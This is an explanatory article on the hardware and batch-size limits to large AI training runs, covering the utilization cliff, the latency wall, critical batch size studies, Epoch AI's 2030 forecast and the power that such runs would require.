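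The cliff is the training compute at which utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain on its own. This threshold is a convention, and utilization need not fall abruptly there. The table gives the results for three-month runs, including four hypothetical versions of the H100. Sparse models are mixture-of-experts models.

| Hardware | Cliff, dense models (FLOP) | Cliff, sparse models (FLOP) |
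|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 3e27 | 2e27 |
| A100 (2020) | 3e28 | 2e29 |
| H100 (2022) | 2e28 | 7e28 |
| H100, all delays cut tenfold | 1e29 | 7e28 |
| H100, NVLink speed across the cluster | 4e29 | 7e29 |
| H100, both changes | 5e31 | 1e32 |
| H100, delays cut tenfold, unlimited network bandwidth | 9e31 | 6e32 |

The simulated values for dense models on existing chips are close to those from the formulas, so the formulas' simplifications introduce little error. However, both methods use the same scaling rules and would share any error in them. A 2e28 FLOP training run corresponds to a dense model with about 13 trillion parameters, and would occupy 2.5 million H100s for three months even at their full rated speed.

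Erdil and Besiroglu used the simulator to estimate how large a training run the hardware of 2012 could have supported. They chose the GTX 580, the gaming GPU used to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom. They found a cliff at 1e26 FLOP, which they describe as enough to train a model as big as GPT-4. The run would have needed 16 million of the GPUs, costing about $5 billion in total. They guessed the delays for the old chip, but the results suggest that the cliff rises more slowly than chip speed. From the GTX 580 to the H100, the cliff rose about 200-fold, while peak chip speed rose about 600-fold, partly because of the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

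### What better hardware could add

For dense models, cutting every delay tenfold raises the H100's cliff by a factor of 5, and extending NVLink's bandwidth to the whole cluster raises it by a factor of 20. Doing both raises it 2,500-fold, because either change alone soon runs into the constraint that the other removes. The resulting cliff of 5e31 is above the baseline wall of 2e31, which is possible because the tenfold cut in delays also raises the wall a hundredfold.

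Such a cut would bring t_L down to 0.9 microseconds, only a few times longer than a single read from main memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think engineers could achieve little more without a fundamentally different technology. Results from Shen and colleagues support that view. Their fastest programs come within 7% of the minimum delay the hardware permits, so better software can't take the network's share much below 2 microseconds on those chips. Hardware latency has improved less since the V100 than any other relevant measure of performance, according to Epoch AI.

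Wider NVLink networks are more plausible. Nvidia already offered a version of its H100 system, the SuperPOD, in which NVLink connects many machines. The formulas suggest that if such a network covered the entire cluster, each copy of the model would be spread over so many chips that its weights could stay in small, fast on-chip memory. Main-memory bandwidth would then no longer matter, and latency would set the limit at 3e30 FLOP. The simulator gives a lower limit, 4e29 FLOP, for a similar case.

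Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the combination of both improvements perhaps unrealistically optimistic, and conclude that better connections might raise the cliff by at most two orders of magnitude. Cost may be a bigger constraint at that scale, since a run of 1e30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at the 2024 H100 rental price of $3.50 an hour.

### The assumptions and their direction

The model of two matrices per block makes the wall too high because it leaves out attention, the part of a Transformer that lets each token use information from other tokens. Epoch AI's 2030 forecast counts four sequential multiplications per layer instead of two. Every step then takes at least twice as long, which lowers the baseline wall to about 6e30 FLOP.

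The Chinchilla rule also makes the estimated wall too high for models as developers now train them. Latency limits the number of training steps, and therefore the number of tokens, to 8.8e15 tokens in the baseline. A model trained on more tokens per parameter reaches this limit at a smaller size, so the wall falls in proportion. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 tokens per parameter, according to Epoch AI's data, and that ratio would halve the wall. Epoch AI also reports that developers train recent open-weight models on about 20 times as much data per active parameter as the rule suggests. At that ratio, the wall is near 1e30 FLOP.

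Many of those models are mixtures of experts, for which the rule's meaning is less clear. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens per parameter active on a given token, but only 22 per parameter overall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph apply the rule to total parameters. Under that choice, sparsity lowers the wall, because each token takes less arithmetic while the number of steps stays the same. Their simulator offsets this by assuming that batch size can grow with the square root of the sparsity, though they had no direct evidence for this.

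Batch size and depth matter through their ratio, B/L. The simulator assumes that the critical batch size grows as compute^(1/6). This follows from a conjecture that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, the part of a model's prediction error that more training or a larger model could remove. Under the Chinchilla results, the reducible loss shrinks roughly as compute^(-1/6). Depth grows as parameters^0.27, based on a curve fitted to the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained. A hundredfold increase in compute then multiplies the batch size by 2.2 and the number of layers by 1.9, so the ratio hardly changes.

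This is why the baseline can use batches of 4 million tokens and 100 layers even for an enormous model, though neither number is a forecast for a model at the wall. Epoch AI calculates that if both grow from GPT-3's scale according to these rules, the wall moves to about 7e31 FLOP. A model at that scale would have roughly 1,350 layers and train on batches of 100 million tokens.

Both rules could be too pessimistic. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test whether their models needed to be that deep, and wider, shallower models would have fewer operations in sequence. Faster growth in batch size would raise both the cliff and the wall, possibly by several orders of magnitude.

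A shortage of data would instead lower the wall. Training at the baseline wall requires 8.8e15 tokens, and the forecast usable supply for 2030, including images, video and repeated passes, is 4e14 to 2e16. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) found that models trained repeatedly on the same text do best with unusually small batches, probably because the noise in the gradient keeps them from memorizing it. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best batch was 3 to 5 times smaller than rules for fresh data predict. The same reduction in batch size at the wall would lower the wall about 8- to 22-fold. Min also extrapolated to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of unique text, and estimated that training it to near its best result could take more than 20 years. This estimate is rough because the largest model in the experiments was almost fifty times smaller,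 but it suggests that sequential steps could limit training far below 2e31 FLOP.

Finally, in the simulated clusters, chips never fail, data moves while arithmetic continues, and the experts in a sparse model share the work equally. Each of these assumptions makes the estimate of the cliff too high. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect failures in clusters of a million or more GPUs to be difficult but probably manageable.

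## What experiments and real training runs show

The utilization cliff and the latency wall both depend on how fast the critical batch size grows with scale, a rate that researchers have measured only on small models. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline, the batch size grows as compute^(1/6), which gives about 27 million tokens for a 2e28 FLOP run. Two published formulas allow much larger batches, and either one moves the cliff by orders of magnitude.

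### How fast the critical batch size grows

The baseline growth rate comes mostly from theory. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), McCandlish and colleagues measured critical batch sizes on various tasks, before large language models existed, and compared them with the gradient noise scale, which measures how much the gradient varies between training examples. Models with lower loss had a larger noise scale, and at equal loss, model size made no difference. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph added an argument from information theory. The closer a model's predictions are to the true distribution of text, the more samples it takes to tell the two apart, and therefore to find a useful direction for the next training step.

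Bi and colleagues at the Chinese lab DeepSeek published a steeper formula in 2024, B = 0.292 × C^0.3271, where B is the batch size in tokens and C is the training compute. Their experiments covered eight compute budgets from 1e17 to 3e20 FLOP, according to the survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023, since updated). The formula gives the optimal batch size, which produces the lowest loss for a fixed model and dataset, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat it as a formula for the critical batch size. The critical batch size is larger, because it marks how far a developer can go in using extra data to train in fewer steps.

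In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of model size and data on critical batch size. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters with batches of about 30,000 to 8 million tokens, and counted the steps each run needed to reach a target loss. They defined the critical batch size as the one at which a run needed 20% more steps than perfect scaling would predict. When models of different sizes were trained on the same 3 billion tokens, their critical batch sizes were almost the same. When a model of 302 million parameters was trained on more tokens, its critical batch size rose about as fast as when model size and data grew together.

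Epoch AI quotes their result as B = 17.75 × D^0.47, where B is the batch size and D is the number of training tokens. A later paper gives the coefficient as 22.91. Under the Chinchilla rule, tokens grow as the square root of compute, so the batch size grows as compute^0.24.

| Batch size grows as | Evidence | Batch at 2e28 FLOP | Utilization cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| compute^0.17 (baseline) | Mostly theory | 27 million tokens | 2e28 FLOP |
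| tokens^0.47 | Models up to 1.2 billion parameters | 105 million tokens | 3e30 FLOP |
| compute^0.33 | Runs up to 3e20 FLOP | 530 million tokens | 3e33 FLOP |

The middle row comes from an exchange between the two groups. Zhang and colleagues published their paper a few days before Epoch AI published its own, and Epoch AI reran its simulation with their formula. Epoch AI concluded that faster growth in batch size was the most plausible way past the latency wall. In a November 2024 blog post, Zhang and colleagues cited the wall as a reason to study batch size and also recommended larger batches.

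Both formulas extrapolate far beyond their data. The longest runs by Zhang and colleagues used about 25 billion tokens, and a Chinchilla-optimal run of 3e30 FLOP would use more than 100,000 times as many. The DeepSeek formula puts the cliff at 3e33 FLOP only if it holds over 13 orders of magnitude of compute, a case Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. A cliff at that scale would also hardly matter in practice, since a run of 3e33 FLOP at the H100's efficiency would take about four times the energy humanity uses in a year.

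### Measurements since 2024

In later experiments for *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained models of 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens, regardless of model size. This closely agrees with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who used a different architecture, dataset and learning-rate schedule, so the agreement is unlikely to come from a quirk of one setup. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues also found that models of different sizes with the same loss had different critical batch sizes, which contradicts the idea behind the baseline that loss determines the critical batch size.

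Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified linear regression problem, the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent below one half. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) points out that such theory covers only a very restricted setting, so it cannot guarantee that the trend continues for language models.

The definition of "critical" matters too. Bergsma and colleagues use the older one, under which a run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum number of tokens to reach a given loss:

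tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + B / B_crit)

By this formula, the 20% threshold of Zhang and colleagues corresponds to a batch a fifth as large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate of the latency wall doesn't account for the extra tokens that large batches require. It assumes training at the critical batch size with 20 tokens per parameter. Under the older definition, half of those tokens just make up for the large batch, so a run at the wall would produce a weaker model than its 2e31 FLOP suggests.

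Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, got a less encouraging result with a different method. They took checkpoints from the training of OLMo, an open language model, at 1 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each checkpoint for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. That size rose quickly early in training, then levelled off at about 17 million tokens. The gradient noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, which casts doubt on its use as a guide to large runs.

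The plateau is already four times the 4 million tokens in the baseline calculation. If the critical batch size stopped at 17 million tokens while models kept getting deeper at the baseline rate, the latency wall would be near 5e30 FLOP. If the batch size kept growing as tokens^0.47, the wall would be near 1e34 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate, which assumes slower batch growth, is 7e31 FLOP. Continued growth looks more likely, because two groups found it by comparing whole training runs, while Merrill and colleagues tested short stretches within runs and used an arbitrary tolerance for "noticeably". They could not tell whether their curves conflict with the square-root law. But a run at 1e34 FLOP would need about 2e17 tokens, ten times the top of the forecast supply for 2030, and training repeatedly on the same text favours smaller batches.

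Developers can also change the batch size during training. Merrill and colleagues started the 1-billion-parameter model with small batches and doubled the size twice as the critical batch size rose. They reached a slightly better loss than the original run with 43% fewer gradient steps. The same reduction in steps for a run at the latency wall would raise the wall about threefold.

Better optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates, might allow even larger batches. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes runs on 10.4 billion tokens in which batches of 2 million tokens did almost as well as batches of 256,000. The formula of Zhang and colleagues gives a critical size of about 0.9 million tokens for that much data. The two studies used different criteria, so this is only a hint. Larger tests are rare because they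 are expensive. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) attributes the lack of research on the closely related optimal batch size to prohibitive costs.

### Depth against width

Fewer layers would help as much as larger batches, since the latency wall depends on the ratio of the two. If models could stay at 100 layers while the batch grew at the baseline rate, the formula would give a wall of about 2e35 FLOP.

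There is less evidence on how a model's shape affects its gains from larger batches. Zhang and colleagues enlarged a model from 151 million parameters to 604 million, either by doubling its width or by quadrupling its depth. Both versions gained equally from larger batches, so choosing the wider model avoids the extra sequential layers without reducing the batch size. The experiment did not establish how wide a very large model can be before its quality suffers.

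Epoch AI reports in its August 2024 forecast of scaling to 2030 that some researchers have removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance. Halving a model's depth would quadruple the latency wall. But the removed layers may still be needed during training, so Epoch AI left this possibility out of its estimate.

### Utilization and networks in practice

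No published training run has been large enough to test the cliff directly. Llama 3.1 405B was trained well below that scale, with average utilization of around 40%. Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days, which would have delivered about 1e26 FLOP at their rated 16-bit speed, and the run took about 4e25 FLOP.

That run was 500 times smaller than the cliff, and at that size the simulator predicts little loss from moving data between chips. Most of the missing 60% must have other causes, such as hardware failures or work the simulator doesn't model. So real clusters have inefficiencies to fix before they reach any fundamental limit.

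Hardware has improved unevenly since the H100. Nvidia's Rubin GPU reads memory 5.7 times as fast as the H100. Its arithmetic is 4 times as fast at 16 bits but almost 9 times as fast at 8 bits, so memory speed has grown at least as much as arithmetic speed only at 16 bits. Nvidia now connects 72 GPUs in one NVLink network, up from 8 in a standard H100 machine. This lets developers split matrices over more chips before using slower links, although a training run at the cliff would need millions of chips. Latency had improved least before 2024, and the gains since then in communication within small groups of chips came from software.

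### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Three months before the data movement paper, Epoch AI published a broader forecast of how large a training run could be by 2030, allowing runs of two to nine months. The forecast compares latency with three other constraints.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 |
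| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would be feasible, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. Such a run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B's. Better chips, 8-bit arithmetic and a run three times as long would cut the power it needs by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. In the median projection, manufacturers would make enough chips for one developer to train with the equivalent of 100 million H100s, which could support a run of 9e29 FLOP.

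The latency range includes the later baseline of 2e31, but the agreement is partly a coincidence because differences in their assumptions largely offset each other. The forecast uses batches of 60 million tokens, the rumoured size for GPT-4, and a run of nine months. Those two differences alone would raise the latency wall about 2,000-fold. The forecast also assumes 13.7 microseconds per matrix multiplication and eight sequential multiplications per layer, or roughly 120 microseconds per layer after rounding, compared with 36 in the later paper. Its model at the limit has about 850 layers instead of 100. Together, the longer delays and greater depth lower the wall about 800-fold. The result is 6e31 FLOP, for a model with 700 trillion parameters.

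That figure assumes the chips sharing a multiplication sit in one machine. If they are instead spread across machines with ordinary InfiniBand connections, Epoch AI estimated 400 microseconds per layer and a limit of 7e30 FLOP. The published range also allows the batch to grow with model size.

The forecast of 2e29 FLOP is ten times the utilization cliff, but the cliff rises with the square of the training time and would be about 1.8e29 FLOP for a nine-month run. By this estimate, the largest run that power allows in 2030 would just reach the scale at which data movement starts to lower chip utilization.

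### When training runs would reach the limits

In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP. The largest known training run when the data movement paper appeared was about 5e25 FLOP. Grok 4 is still 40 times below the cliff and 40,000 times below the latency wall.

If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year from mid-2025, it reaches 2e28 FLOP in late 2027 and 2e31 in early 2032. At fourfold growth, the dates are early 2028 and early 2033. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that training runs would reach 2e28 FLOP in about three years, which also points to late 2027. These dates depend on an uncertain starting point, because leading developers have become more secretive and may have trained larger models without disclosing the compute.

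### Training across sites and reinforcement learning

A developer without enough power at one location could use data parallelism to spread a training run over several data centres. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra at more than one site.

Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre linking sites across the United States. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around the loop, and combining gradients takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds per step. A 300-day training run could fit 240 million steps, enough for 6e31 FLOP with batches of 60 million tokens. Epoch AI therefore did not expect distance to be the limiting factor.

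The conclusion depends on the batch size and the length of the run. In a three-month run with 4-million-token batches, the same delay would limit training to about 2.5e28 FLOP, a thousandth of the baseline wall. Bandwidth between sites is easier to expand. A single 2024 network switch would have limited a 300-day run to 3e28 FLOP, but Epoch AI expects connections by 2030 that could support 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

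The latency wall's formula assumes that the training text already exists, so the chips can process all its tokens at once. This assumption fails for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by producing answers and receiving scores for them, because the model must produce each answer one token at a time. With 100 layers and 9 microseconds per multiplication, each token takes at least 1.8 milliseconds, and an answer of 100,000 tokens takes three minutes. If every update waited for such answers, three months would allow only about 44,000 updates, compared with 2.2 billion at the wall.

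However, separate groups of chips can generate different answers without exchanging data until the next update. A developer can therefore use far more compute per update, until more answers no longer improve the update. Synthetic text for later training can be generated the same way. Epoch AI estimates that generating it could take about as much compute as the training itself, and notes that DeepMind used roughly 100 times more compute on simulated games for AlphaGo Zero than on training the network. The total compute behind a model could therefore exceed 2e31 FLOP even if no single pretraining run did.

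### The power needed to reach the wall

A three-month training run of 2e31 FLOP requires 2.5e24 operations per second. At the H100's efficiency of 1.4e12 FLOP/J, the chips alone would draw 1.8 terawatts, almost four times the average output of all US power stations in 2023. At the FP16 energy ceiling of 2.9e14 FLOP/J, they would draw about 9 gigawatts, close to the 8 gigawatts that Epoch AI thought the best-supplied US developer could devote to one run by 2030.

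These figures leave out networking and cooling, and they assume full utilization, which a training run at the latency wall could not achieve. Epoch AI puts the H100's total power at 1,700 watts per chip instead of 700, which would raise the first figure to 4.4 terawatts.

Chips will not have reached the efficiency limit by 2032, when the trend in training compute reaches the latency wall. If efficiency improved by 40% a year for ten years after the H100, the chips for a run at the wall would need about 60 gigawatts. At 20% a year, the recent rate for 16-bit efficiency, they would still need about 290 gigawatts. A three-month run at the cliff, 2e28 FLOP, would need only 1.8 gigawatts for the chips, even at the H100's efficiency.
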